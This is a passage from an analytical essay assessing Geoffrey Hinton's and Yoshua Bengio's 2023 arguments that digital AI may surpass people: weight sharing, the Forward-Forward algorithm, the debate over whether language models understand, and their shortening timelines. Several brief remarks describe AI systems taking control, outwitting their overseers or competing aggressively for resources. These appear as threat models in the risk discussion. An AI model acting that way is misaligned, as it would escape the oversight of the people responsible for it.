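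10¹² weights × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

over the link: 1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ (4 × 10¹¹ bits per second) = 40 seconds

by speech: 1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ (39 bits per second) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 13,000 years

The link is about ten billion times faster, but this figure is badly misleading because a bit of weight data is not equivalent to a bit of knowledge.

A million words of plain text take up about 50 million bits. If one of the copies reads that text and sends the others a change for each of its trillion weights, its message is more than 300,000 times as long as the text. The copy could have sent the text itself in about a tenth of a millisecond. Engineers can also often round weights to a quarter as many bits with little harm to the model, which means many of the bits carry almost no information.

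Speech conveys more than its bit rate suggests because the listener already knows so much. "The bridge is closed" takes a second or two to say but can change a driver's plans for the whole day. *Analyzing the benefits of communication channels between deep learning models* (2019) starts from the puzzle of how people convey very complex surroundings through a narrow channel. In its experiments, networks that each saw only part of a scene learned a small shared language, and they classified what they saw more easily once they could use it.

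Sending weights saves the copies the work of learning. Information has been easy to copy since the printing press, but each student who receives an anatomy textbook must still spend a year or more studying it. A copy of a model that receives new weights has nothing left to study. The fair comparison is therefore between 40 seconds and the time a person takes to master a subject. If that is four years, the ratio is about three million, which is far below ten billion but still large enough to support Hinton's argument.

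The rate of 39 bits per second restricts what one person can get from another, but it doesn't limit how fast people learn on their own. Human senses take in gigabits per second. Paradromics, a brain implant company, discusses an essay in which the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour expresses only 10 to 50 bits per second. A toddler learns about falling cups and faces by looking and touching, without anyone saying a word.

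Some researchers think this restriction is part of what makes people intelligent. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) argues that people teach, use language and gradually accumulate culture because they can't transfer data directly, and suggests that machines without this limit may lack those features. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning professor at Cambridge, goes further. Genewein and colleagues report his view that people had to form deep models of the world and of each other because they could communicate so little, and that a machine with plenty of bandwidth may never need to.

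Lawrence may be right about how human abstractions arose, but language models learn from text written by people with that bottleneck, and they appear to pick up many of those abstractions from it. Genewein and colleagues make roughly this reply and leave open whether it is enough. Lawrence's objection would be stronger against a machine that had learned only from raw sensor data.

### Forward-Forward

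Weight sharing would give digital machines an advantage even if they learned no better than a brain from each experience. A research project that disappointed Hinton also led him to suspect that they do learn better.

In his last years at Google, Hinton was looking for a way to train networks on analog hardware, which backpropagation isn't suited to. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) lists the difficulties. To compute the right change for each weight, backpropagation needs perfect knowledge of what every part of the network did between input and output, and nobody has that knowledge about irregular analog parts. It also has to store all those intermediate results and send errors back through the layers, which takes memory and power. As far as neuroscientists can tell, brains don't learn this way.

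At the end of 2022, Hinton proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm. Where backpropagation runs once forwards through the network and once backwards, the new method runs forwards twice, as *LightFF* (2024) explains. Take a network that is learning to read handwritten digits. On one pass it gets an image of a 7 together with the label "7". On the other it gets an image of a 7 with the label "3", which is wrong. Each layer computes a number called its goodness, the sum of the squares of its units' outputs:

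goodness = y₁² + y₂² + … + yₙ²

Each layer adjusts its own weights to push its goodness above a threshold when the label is right and below it when the label is wrong. It then rescales its outputs to a standard overall size before passing them on, because otherwise the next layer could distinguish right labels from wrong ones by size alone, without learning anything new. To classify a new image, the network runs it with each of the ten labels and picks the one with the highest total goodness.

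The method sends no errors backwards, and each layer can learn without information about how the others work. An engineer could put an analog component with unknown properties in the middle of the network, and the layers on either side would keep learning. The method may also resemble biological learning. *Emerging NeoHebbian Dynamics in Forward-Forward Learning* (2024) argues that, with this definition of goodness, the method is equivalent to an updated form of Hebb's rule, the idea that a connection strengthens when the cells at both ends are active together.

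The forward-forward algorithm worked on the toy problems in Hinton's own paper, though it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and did slightly less well on examples it had not seen. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* reproduced his results on handwritten digits and tried the method on film reviews, both tiny tasks compared with training a language model. Others have since adapted it to the convolutional networks used for images, as in *Training Convolutional Neural Networks with the Forward-Forward algorithm* (2023), which a journal accepted in October 2025.

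In *The Godfather in Conversation*, a University of Toronto interview from June 2023, Hinton said his brain-like learning procedures worked in small networks, but the larger he made the networks, the more the digital ones trained with backpropagation outperformed them. He had always blamed his procedures. Then he realized that "it might not be my fault" and that the digital systems might be better. He said he suddenly changed his mind then about how long superintelligence would take.

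This is a convincing account of Hinton's reasoning, because he had tried for decades to make the brain-like method win and had more reason than almost anyone to want it to. It is weaker as evidence about brains, since his failure has at least two possible explanations. The brain's way of learning may be worse than backpropagation, or it may be very good and nobody has found it yet. The brain is an analog system that learns with about 100 trillion connections, so some procedure evidently works at that size. In the abstract, Hinton carefully claimed only that backpropagation scales better than any procedure "yet found" for analog hardware.

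### Whether backpropagation beats the brain

Hinton had another reason to suspect that backpropagation was better. Hamilton reported in May 2023 that Hinton compared the brain's 100 trillion connections with the trillion or so, at most, in a large language model. GPT-4 nevertheless contained far more knowledge than any one person, Hinton argued, so maybe it had "a much better learning algorithm". His estimate of how much more varied from about a thousand times as much, in the talk that Brown described, to thousands of times as much in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, a later version of the Cambridge lecture. At a thousand times, the model would store 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection as the brain.

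This is the least secure step in the argument. The count includes only knowledge that people write down. A brain also uses its connections to recognize a friend from behind, catch a ball and keep the body balanced on ice, and nobody has a way to count these abilities as facts. A connection in the brain also may not be equivalent to one number in a computer.

Hinton also draws two conclusions from the observation that chatbots know far more than a person. In the later lecture, he says they know thousands of times more because thousands of copies pooled what they learned. In the remark that Hamilton quotes, he says their knowledge suggests a better algorithm. The more of that knowledge we explain by the amount of text the copies read between them, the less we need a better algorithm to explain it. The amount of text doesn't explain how so much knowledge fits into so few connections, but that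 shows only that backpropagation is good at compression.

Brains may well be good at a different task, learning from limited experience. A life of eighty years lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so a person has some 40,000 brain connections for every second of experience. A language model has a trillion connections and trains on trillions of words. The brain has to learn as much as possible from each event, while the model has far more experience than its connections can store. A learning method that suits one of these situations may not suit the other, so which of the two learns better depends on the task.

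People need far fewer examples than neural networks do. A child who has seen one giraffe can usually recognize the next. Bengio attributes this ability to inductive biases, tricks that evolution built into the brain's structure and way of learning, and he thinks AI in 2023 still lacked them. Hamilton also reports Hinton's answer, which is that networks learn slowly only during training, and that a trained model can learn new things very quickly.

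This reply has some merit. An adult who learns a card game from one explanation draws on decades of experience and a few hundred million years of evolution, so it is fair to let the model draw on its training. However, a model that learns a new game from a few examples in a conversation normally does so without changing its weights. It loses the lesson when the conversation ends, and its other copies don't receive it, as they could if the model had learned it in training.

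Later work has not settled the comparison. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year for over a decade, and perhaps sixfold a year by a recent estimate. This steadily erodes the brain's energy advantage, since evolution can't improve the brain that quickly. But a program that needs less computation may well still need just as many examples to learn from.

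Hinton now puts less weight on the amount of data than he did in the Cambridge lecture. In June 2026 he said that language models could get "hugely smarter without a lot more data", and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought so too (Fortune (2026)). Pooling is valuable when copies of a model train on different data, and they can train on the internet for the first time only once. To keep improving after that, models must either find a way that needs little new data or generate new experience themselves. Genewein and colleagues think that training on a system's own interactions, in simulations and in the real world, might get round a shortage of good data, which would make pooling valuable again.

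### Bengio's Hypothesis 2

Bengio immediately took up the argument in a more cautious form. Hypothesis 2 in his *How Rogue AIs may Arise* is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would end up more intelligent than people, thanks to "additional technological advantages". The two main reasons he gives are that an AI system can copy itself onto other computers and combine the experience of all the copies, and that it can read the whole internet fairly quickly because computers take in information so much faster than people.

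Bengio's essay came out three days before Hinton spoke in Cambridge, so the idea can't have come from the lecture. Bengio may have picked it up from Hinton's interviews earlier that month. He may equally have worked it out himself, since the training methods were familiar to everyone in the field. By the end of June, his FAQ directed readers to a particular minute of a recording of Hinton, and in July he told the Senate that Hinton had emphasized the idea at a recent conference. He also told the senators that AI systems can last almost indefinitely and that their programs can spread between computers as viruses do. Their joint paper that October included the point that AI systems can "communicate at a far higher bandwidth" than people, as quoted in Obsolete, a publication about AI.

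Hinton suggests that digital learning may already be better than the brain's. Bengio argues more conditionally that if brains are biological machines and people can work out the principles behind human intelligence (his Hypothesis 1), a computer using those principles would surpass human intelligence. His argument doesn't depend on backpropagation being better than the brain's method, so he can accept that researchers still have things to learn from what evolution produced.

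This makes Bengio's version harder to dispute. Anyone who accepts that a machine could learn as well as a person, but doubts that it could do better, has to explain why copying it, speeding it up and giving it more memory wouldn't help. Genewein and colleagues list six such advantages of digital systems, including faster thinking and much larger working memory, and only one of the six is the sharing of experience. All six grow as computers improve. They conclude that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we consider many systems working together. But Bengio's more cautious Hypothesis 2 doesn't include a date by which machines will learn as well as people, whereas Hinton's bolder claim, if true, means that the hardest part is already over.

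### Learning more and being more intelligent

In the Cambridge abstract, Hinton moves from "better at acquiring knowledge" to "more intelligent" within a single sentence, but everything before it concerns only acquiring knowledge. Someone who had memorized an encyclopedia would know more than Einstein did, but that knowledge alone would not have enabled them to discover relativity. Hinton's conclusion needs a further premise, perhaps that a mind with enough knowledge starts to see connections that less knowledgeable minds miss, or that compressing so much text into so few weights forces a network to find the patterns behind it. Hinton believes something like this, and it is a large part of why he thinks language models understand what they say.

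Hinton's argument doesn't support the idea that digital systems will become omniscient. Copies of a model can share only what at least one of them has had the chance to learn, and pooling that knowledge brings diminishing returns. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, overlooked these limits when he described an "ever-compounding acquisition of virtual omniscience" in writing about Hinton's February 2024 lecture at Oxford.

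The gap mattered more in 2023 than it does now. The best evidence for machine intelligence then was a chatbot that knew a little about everything, which weight sharing would produce with or without much intelligence. By June 2026, Genewein and colleagues could point to AI systems that had constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Those tasks take more than knowing a lot of facts. But the results came partly from letting models reason for longer and training them by trial and error, which Hinton's 2023 argument barely covered, so they support his conclusion more than his reasons for it.

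A system could be far more intelligent than people and still do only what they ask, so an argument about learning can't show by itself that anyone is at risk. Hinton seems to have felt the need to say more about this as he repeated the lecture. He gave it as the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* in 2024 and the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in June 2025, both times under the title "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?" In the Cambridge abstract, he goes no further than machines more intelligent than people. In the longer abstract with the newer title, he adds that if a digital superintelligence "ever wanted to take control", people probably couldn't stop it.

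Weight sharing does not explain why it would want to. In the same abstract, Hinton argues that digital intelligences should be less prone to religion and war because they are immortal and did not evolve. Yet at Oxford, according to Gardels, he expected superintelligences to compete for resources and the most aggressive ones to win.

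## The claim that language models understand and reason

Hinton believes that language models understand. This matters because pooling what thousands of copies have learned is alarming only if they have learned something important. If a model has worked out something about the things its training text describes, a better model should work out more. But if it only recombines phrases from that text, the copies share just a large stock of phrases, and their fluent answers are poor evidence that a later model could plan a cyberattack or outwit the people in charge of it. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview from November 2023, he said he had very recently come to think that digital intelligences "might already be as good as us". He felt he had to speak about the threat because of this conclusion and how well digital intelligences share knowledge.

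### Predicting the next word

People who think chatbots are overrated often call them glorified autocomplete. Hinton replied in The New Yorker's profile that they had not thought through what really good autocomplete would require. He argued that a program can become very good at predicting the next word only if it understands what the text is about, so training it to predict amounts to "forcing it to understand". Suppose a story has Anna leave a tub of ice cream on a hot stove, and then continues "An hour later it had". A program that has learned only which words tend to follow "it had" will probably predict "been". To predict "melted", it needs something that functions as knowledge of what heat does to ice cream.

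Hinton thinks people write in much the same way as language models. Joshua Rothman, who wrote the profile, objected in the WNYC Studios interview that he chooses what to say when he writes. Hinton answered that a word comes to mind halfway through a sentence because it fits, and the writer has no idea why it came. He said that choosing it draws on "more or less everything you ever learned".

The argument depends heavily on the words "really good", because a program can predict fairly well without understanding anything. Hinton used to teach this himself. Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, in *Learning to predict the next word*, a set of slides from an online course about a decade before ChatGPT, describe the trigram method, which for years was the best one available. It counts how often each run of three words occurs in a large body of text:

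probability of c after "a b" = (count of "a b c") / (count of "a b")

If "put the" occurs 1,000 times and "put the kettle" 40 times, the program gives "kettle" a probability of 4%. Nobody would say that this table of counts understands what a kettle is. The slides add that words "can be predicted quite well without full understanding". This doesn't contradict what Hinton said in 2023, but it means that prediction requires understanding only above some level of accuracy, which he has not specified. To know whether a network has passed that level, we have to look at what it has learned.

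The slides also show a limitation of using a table of counts. Reading "the cat got squashed in the garden on friday" should help a program predict the words of "the dog got flattened in the yard on monday". The trigram method gets no help from the first sentence because it treats "cat" and "dog" as unrelated words. Storing words as sets of features would help a lot, because "cat" and "dog" share many features. The right features are hard to find, but in 1985 Hinton built a small network that found them itself.

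### The family-tree network

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) used two invented families of twelve, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same shape. The trees contain twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, which yield 104 facts of the form "Colin has-father James". A neural network received the first two terms and had to supply the third, so in a sense it was predicting the next word.

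Each person had one input unit, which was on only when the question was about that person. Nothing in the input showed that Colin was young or English, or that he had more in common with his sister Charlotte than with an Italian grandfather. But the 24 input units for people fed into a layer of only six units, too few to have one for each person, so the network did better when it represented people by features that many of them shared. The twelve input units for relationships fed into a separate group of six. Both groups fed into a middle layer of twelve units, which fed into another six and then into the 24 output units, one for each possible answer.

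Hinton trained the network by backpropagation on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, until it got every one right. He then looked at the weights leading to the six units that described people. One unit mostly separated the English from the Italians. Another recorded which generation a person belonged to, and was moderately active for the middle generation. A third recorded the branch of the family. Nobody had labeled the people by generation or branch. None of the six units recorded a person's sex, which was surprising until Hinton noticed that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always a woman.

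The features were useful because later layers learned how they interact. For example, if the person is in the third generation and the relationship points one generation up, the answer must be in the second generation. Hinton called a step like this a micro-inference. Several micro-inferences together can narrow 24 candidates down to James.

Hinton trained the network twice, from different random starting weights, and tested it each time on the four facts it had not seen. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Eight answers are a very small sample, but a guess among 24 people would usually be wrong. Simple word association would do even worse, because the training examples paired the person in each question with wrong answers and never with the right one. Training the network to predict had therefore led it to learn a structure that none of its examples stated, and Hinton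 says the same happens in large models.

In 1986 Hinton proposed listing the people who switched a unit on instead of saying that the unit meant "old", which would "avoid awkward questions about whether the network really understands what old means". But he now says that language models do understand. The abstract of his 2025 lecture at the University of Bristol describes today's models as descendants of the tiny 1986 model and says they understand language "in much the same way as we do". According to R&D World, he also says that he introduced the little model as a theory of how people learn what words mean, not as a technology. The 1986 paper supports this account, since it is about concepts and appeared at a cognitive science conference. But it also describes its learning procedure as highly implausible as an account of real brains. The family-tree network therefore supports, at most,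 the view that people and machines end up with similar representations, whether or not they learn them in the same way.

Hinton thinks the network also settled an old dispute about meaning. In one theory, a word's meaning is a set of features, and in the other, it lies in the word's relationships to other words. His network learned the features from the relationships and could then work out relationships from them, so he considers the theories compatible. A large language model does the same with far more features. In WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he explained that the model turns "cat" into a long list of numbers that captures how cats resemble other things, whereas with a bare symbol we can tell only whether it is the same as another symbol.

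The sentence "She scrommed him with the frying pan," from the course slides, is a good example of how much meaning context can supply. Anyone who reads it has a fair idea of what "scrommed" means. But unlike a language model, most readers have also picked up a frying pan.

### Jokes and false memories

Hinton's own tests of large models were more casual. He once answered an interview request from Fox News with "Fox News is an oxy moron," then asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. According to The New Yorker, it replied that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. Hinton pointed out the space before "moron" and was astonished when ChatGPT added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

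Calling something an oxymoron is an old insult, so the first half of this explanation could have come from similar jokes in the training text. The OxyContin half is harder to explain that way, although ChatGPT produced it only after a hint from Hinton. This single anecdote is weaker evidence than the family-tree experiment, where Hinton knew exactly what was in the network's training data.

Chatbots also make things up, which critics take as a sign that they don't know what they are talking about. Hinton, who prefers the psychologists' word "confabulation", says that people do it all the time too, because a brain, like a network, keeps no recordings. It reconstructs a memory from the strengths of its connections and sometimes gets it wrong. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton AI and our future* summarizes a lecture in Hobart, Australia, where he gave the example of John Dean, the White House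 lawyer who testified about President Nixon's part in the Watergate cover-up. Dean described meetings in detail without knowing that there were tapes. The tapes later showed that he had many details wrong, though he was right that there had been a cover-up.

In a talk in Toronto in October 2023, Hinton gave Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, as an example of confabulation. He said Marcus was confabulating when he described the networks as pasting together text from the web, because they store weights and no text. Marcus replied early the next year, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, that he had only ever meant "pastiche" as an analogy, and that networks do in effect store some text. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times had produced a hundred examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages after a short prompt. Marcus also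 objected to the comparison with human memory. ChatGPT had once stated that he owned a pet chicken called Henrietta. He suspected that it had confused him with Gary Oswalt, the illustrator of the book *Henrietta Gets a Nest*, and said he had never met a person who made up anything so outlandish except as a joke.

Marcus is right about stored text, but a model that has memorized some passages may still understand others. The family-tree network memorized 100 facts and could also answer questions about new ones. Hinton's account of how the errors arise is more convincing. In all four test questions, the network slightly activated the matching member of the other family as well as the right person. The features that let it answer a new question about an English aunt also made it slightly activate an Italian one, and a language model could confuse one Gary with another in a similar way. But the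 comparison with Dean is too generous to the chatbot. Dean had been in the room and got the main point right, whereas ChatGPT had no real chicken to recall and gave no sign of noticing that.

### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, gave the opposing view its best-known phrase. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as "stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to statistics about how they combine, without reference to meaning.

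Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that a model that learns only from text has nothing from which to learn meaning. In slides for a talk, Bender (2024) defines form as the marks on a page or the sounds in the air, and meaning as the relationship between those forms and something outside language. A model trained only on text gets only the forms. She and Alexander Koller illustrated the point in 2020 with a story about an octopus that taps the undersea cable between two castaways. It learns which messages usually follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. The impersonation works until the other castaway meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it has no useful reply.

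The octopus has overheard only two people, whereas language models learn from the web, which has plenty of text about bears and sticks, and a chatbot can give quite sensible advice about both. Bender can answer that the chatbot still doesn't know what its advice means, because she defines meaning as requiring a connection to something outside the text. But if we accept that definition, nothing a text-only system does could count as evidence against her claim, and the claim is no longer a reason to feel safe. Instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous if the system that wrote them doesn't know, in her sense, what a weapon is.

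The 2021 paper warned about the energy that large models use, the biases they absorb and their power to deceive. Other people used its parrot comparison to argue that AI would not amount to much.

### LeCun's objection about world models

LeCun's claim can be tested, because he predicts what text-trained models will be unable to do. In 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that most human knowledge, and all animal knowledge, is never put into words. The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI* quotes their conclusion that systems trained on language alone would not approach human intelligence "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe".

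LeCun agrees with Hinton that prediction can lead to understanding. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he spent at least ten years training systems to predict what happens next in videos, hoping they would come to understand how the world works. He was surprised by how well prediction worked for text, but he still thinks text is the wrong thing to predict.

Text-trained models lack what he calls a world model. Given the present state of the world and an action someone might take, a world model predicts the state that would follow:

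state now + imagined action → next state

Someone moving a sofa through a narrow doorway can imagine tilting it, see that it would jam, and imagine another angle before lifting it. LeCun calls this planning by search. He says a pure language model does no search and only produces one word after another. Some newer systems generate many candidate answers and have a second network pick the best, but he considers this a very primitive form of search and says such systems are no longer pure language models.

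Experiments on small networks count against the strong form of this objection. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered this representation as if a disc had changed colour, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. This shows that the network was using the representation, and so had learned a world model, though of a very small world, by predicting the next item in a sequence. Othello is an easy case because the moves completely determine the position. Text can't completely determine the state of a kitchen, so the result doesn't show that a large language model represents kitchens well.

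There is also some evidence that language models plan. Researchers at Anthropic traced the computations inside their model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it plans some words before writing them and works backwards from them. This is much simpler than the planning needed for a physical task such as moving a sofa through a doorway.

LeCun's objection would not remove the danger even if he were entirely right. He says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. He denies that language models will get there, and he now runs a company that is trying a different design. His argument therefore supports a longer timeline, but only until developers add what language models lack.

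### Bengio's narrower claim

Bengio's position in 2023 was between Hinton's and LeCun's. In his June FAQ, he wrote that AI had rapidly gained a mastery of language and could capture understanding "at an intuitive (i.e. system 1) level". He agreed with his imaginary sceptic that fundamental pieces of system 2 were still missing, and listed reasoning, a model of the world, causality and the ability to estimate one's own uncertainty. This was still a large concession for Bengio, who in 2018 had doubted that a computer could learn what words mean from text alone.

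Bengio and Hinton differed partly because Hinton thinks people think mostly by intuition. Hinton and colleagues say in their slides that people reach many everyday conclusions by "seeing" the answer, with no conscious steps, and that even someone applying explicit rules has to see which rule to apply. If that is right, a machine with very good intuition already has most of what human thinking requires. But if deliberate reasoning is a separate ability, as Bengio thought, a machine can sound intelligent and still fail at problems that need several steps.

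Early models did fail in this way. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, describe tests they ran for a 2020 article. They wrote about 80 short passages that called for common sense and had GPT-3 continue nearly all of them at two settings. Of the 157 continuations, they judged 71 to be successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. They were looking for weaknesses, so GPT-3 probably did better in ordinary use. Still, a system that grasped the situations it was writing about should not have failed nearly half the time.

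GPT-4 was much better but could still make odd mistakes. In one test, a speaker said that the wet newspaper that had fallen off the table was their favourite newspaper, and that their favourite newspaper had fired its editor. Asked whether "the wet newspaper that fell down off the table" could replace "my favorite newspaper" in the second sentence, GPT-4 answered yes, even though the newspaper that fell is a sheaf of paper and the one that fired its editor is a company.

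Other failures came from changes that should make no difference. A reader who used language models for work every day commented on Marcus's post that asking for the answer in a different format could produce a completely different answer. LeCun similarly says in LeCun and Manyika that developers train their models on the common versions of a question, and that a system that seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid" when given a version the training did not cover. A person who knows how to do a sum can usually still do it after someone rewords it, so these failures suggest that the model had learned the wording along with the method.

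By 2024 Bengio had largely lost interest in whether language models really understood. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he agreed that AI lacks "true" intelligence if that means the human kind, but he called this "a distraction" in a conversation about catastrophe. He cared about what a system could achieve and how well it solved problems. He still thought that chatbots reasoned and planned less well than people. But he pointed out that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, planned better than people within its narrow domain, and he saw the remaining task as combining that ability with GPT-4's knowledge. He also noted that many people reason badly and give answers with no basis in fact.

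This is surely right about a system that already exists. An AI that empties someone's bank account does the same harm whether or not it understands banking. But the point is less helpful for forecasting, which Bengio needed to do in 2023. If a model answers by matching questions to ones it has seen, we should expect it to fail on new problems, and taking over from people would involve many new problems. The argument about understanding was always partly about how far models' abilities would extend, and Bengio could set it aside only because those abilities kept extending.

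### Subjective experience

Hinton also makes the separate claim that chatbots have subjective experience. He distinguishes the two claims in the abstract of his July 2023 keynote, *Two Paths to Intelligence*, which begins with whether language models understand what they are saying and ends with the "contentious issue" of subjective experience.

Hinton's usual example is a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. Someone puts an object in front of it, and it points at the object correctly. Then they secretly put a prism over the lens, and it points to one side. When told about the prism, the chatbot says that the object was straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience that the object was off to one side. Hinton argues that the chatbot is using the words just as people do. In his view, reporting a subjective experience means saying what the world would have to be like for one's senses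 to be working properly. In *Hinton*, a set of notes on one of Hinton's lectures, Daniliants describes this as a denial that experience takes place in a special inner theatre.

Many people will feel that this leaves out what it is like to see the object, which is what they wanted explained. If experience involves more than correctly reporting a perceptual error, the prism example shows only that a machine can make the report. Hinton denies that it involves anything more, and the example won't persuade someone who thinks it does.

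The argument about risk doesn't depend on whether language models understand and reason. In the WNYC Studios interview, Hinton gives the example of a chess computer. Nothing inside it thinks "I want to win", he says, but its wiring makes it try to win. An opponent can lose to it whether or not it has that thought. Bengio likewise says it isn't clear that human-level AI would need consciousness, and that the systems' abilities and intentions will matter most. Hinton has said that he seldom discusses machine consciousness in public because it puts people off his warnings about safety.

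### Reasoning since 2023

AI has since solved hard problems that were new to it. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems every year for the world's best school students. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five, enough for a gold medal. Genewein and colleagues reported that by June 2026 AI had also proved a result about the equations of fluid flow.

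The parrot comparison was wrong as a forecast of what language models would be able to do, although one can still say that they recombine what they have read, as mathematicians do. Marcus's judgement that their understanding was "at best superficial" was also wrong, at least in mathematics, where superficial arguments fail when checked. Bengio's 2023 assessment is out of date too, because deliberate reasoning, the main thing he thought was missing, is now what AI does best in some fields. He did see how this might happen, and suggested in the FAQ keeping the existing kind of network and training it further so that it could reason and plan.

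The proofs do less to settle the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun. Models now learn to reason partly by trial and error, so their success doesn't show that prediction alone would have been enough. LeCun had noted that this kind of training is easiest when the output is a program or a proof, because a computer can check it. For most other questions, a person has to judge whether the answer is good.

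Much of research is work of that kind, including choosing a question and judging whether a result is interesting. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun accepts that AI may come to judge its own results in some fields, but he expects scientists to direct it for a long time, much as an adviser directs a doctoral student. This is a forecast rather than a test result, and LeCun is building a rival to language models.

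He also says that people can predict how reliable their own predictions are, and that future AI should be able to do the same. In 2023, Bengio also included estimating one's own uncertainty in his list of abilities that AI still lacked. Lacking this ability is a serious weakness in a researcher, but it would matter less for a machine trying to break into a computer, because it would be clear at once whether the attempt had worked.

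## Faster progress and shorter timelines

Hinton and Bengio had both accepted for years that machines might one day outdo people. The danger became urgent for them in 2023 because each cut his forecast of when this would happen to five to 20 years. They reached this range by different reasoning, and Hinton was much less sure of it than Bengio.

### The forecasts

The first two rows give their earlier views as they recalled them after changing their minds.

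| Date | Who | What he forecast | When it would come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023, as recalled in May 2023 | Hinton | AI smarter than people | "30 to 50 years or even longer away" |
| Before 2023, as recalled in June 2023 | Bengio | Superhuman AI | 20 to 100 years |
| May 2023 | Hinton | AI smarter than people | 5 to 20 years, but "I wouldn't rule out a year or two" |
| 2023 | Hinton | Human-level AI | "Maybe only five years away" |
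| 2023 | Bengio | AI smarter than people | "as few as five years, I don't know" |
| June 2023 | Bengio | Superhuman AI | 5 to 20 years, as a 95% confidence interval |
| August 2023 | Bengio | Human-level AI | "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence" |
| February 2024 | Hinton | AI smarter than people | Within 20 years, "with a probability of 0.5" |
| April 2025 | Hinton | Superintelligence | 4 to 19 years, with "a good chance" of 10 or less |
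| August 2025 | Hinton | Human-level AI | "between five and 20 years" |
| October 2025 | Bengio | Human-level planning | Within 5 years, if a trend continues |
| May 2026 | Hinton | AI better than the best mathematicians | Within a decade |
| May 2026 | Hinton | AI to match Einstein | Perhaps within 20 years |
| November 2026 | Hinton | AI smarter than people | Had been saying perhaps within 10 years |

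Hinton told the New York Times that his old estimate was 30 to 50 years, DW reported. Five weeks earlier, he had told CBS that until quite recently he expected 20 to 50 years, so his memory of the old forecast was approximate. He gave his new range of five to 20 years to Alex Hern of The Guardian, in an interview that Technology Times reprinted, but would not rule out a year or two, or 100 years. He also qualified the shorter figure he gave NPR with a "maybe", as Musto reported for Fox News.

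Hinton's range, from next year to the next century, is too wide to be much of a forecast. He offered it mainly to show that he had lost his old confidence. He told Hern he had lost it because he realized that digital intelligence is probably much better than biological intelligence. His shorter timeline therefore depended heavily on the argument about weight sharing and backpropagation. He also gave the Times a simpler argument: compare what AI could do five years ago with what it can do now, then "take the difference and propagate it forwards".

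Bengio's figures look more exact, but they are slightly inconsistent. In June he gave a range of years with 95% confidence, and in August he gave the same range with only 90%. If the remaining probability is split equally above and below the range, the chance that AI would take more than 20 years doubled from 2.5% to 5%. He probably meant nothing by the change. He also switched from superhuman to human-level AI, which matters less because he believed that human-level AI would lead automatically to superhuman AI.

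His accounts of what he used to think vary more. The June FAQ gives 20 to 100 years, and the August essay gives "decades to centuries". On The New Yorker Radio Hour he said that most AI researchers, himself included, had expected something like ChatGPT in perhaps 10 or 20 years and human-level intelligence in perhaps 50. Fifty years fits the FAQ's range, but centuries do not. In 2018 he had refused to give Ford any date, so the range of 20 to 100 years looks like a number he put on a vague impression after he had given it up.

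### The inference from scale

Bengio had expected a long wait because he thought deliberate reasoning would need ingredients that neural networks lacked. Nobody knew what those ingredients were or how long it would take to find them.

GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better than ChatGPT had at its release. In his August essay, Bengio wrote that OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and only used more computing power and trained for longer or on more and better data. If so, companies could buy at least some of the progress he had expected to wait for, and ChatGPT's success was drawing billions of dollars into the field. In the FAQ, Bengio wrote that the rest of the gap might close "in just a few years with minor algorithmic changes".

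He also had a more personal reason. For over two years he had been working on a new way to train large networks that might supply the missing reasoning. He now saw two routes to human-level AI, and his old timeline would hold only if both failed. Scaling alone might produce good reasoning, and if it didn't, an idea that someone was already working on might.

This was a sensible inference from incomplete information. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's design, so Bengio had to guess how little had changed. Some of ChatGPT's usefulness also came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. That technique was new to most users and had little to do with scale. And a researcher's hopes for his own method are weak evidence, because most promising methods disappoint, as Hinton's brain-like learning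 procedures had.

The inference has held up fairly well. Within about two years, developers had made models far better at reasoning by training existing kinds of networks further, without needing a new theory of intelligence.

Scaling has an obvious limit because the supply of good text runs out. In New York in May 2026, Hinton said that a model can get past this limit by learning from contradictions among its own beliefs, as reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Suppose a model believes that all swans are white and also that Australia has black swans. If it finds the conflict by reasoning, then one of the beliefs or a step in the reasoning must be wrong, and the model can use that as a training signal without reading anything new. Hinton compared this to AlphaGo, which began by imitating expert players and far surpassed them once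 it was learning from its own games.

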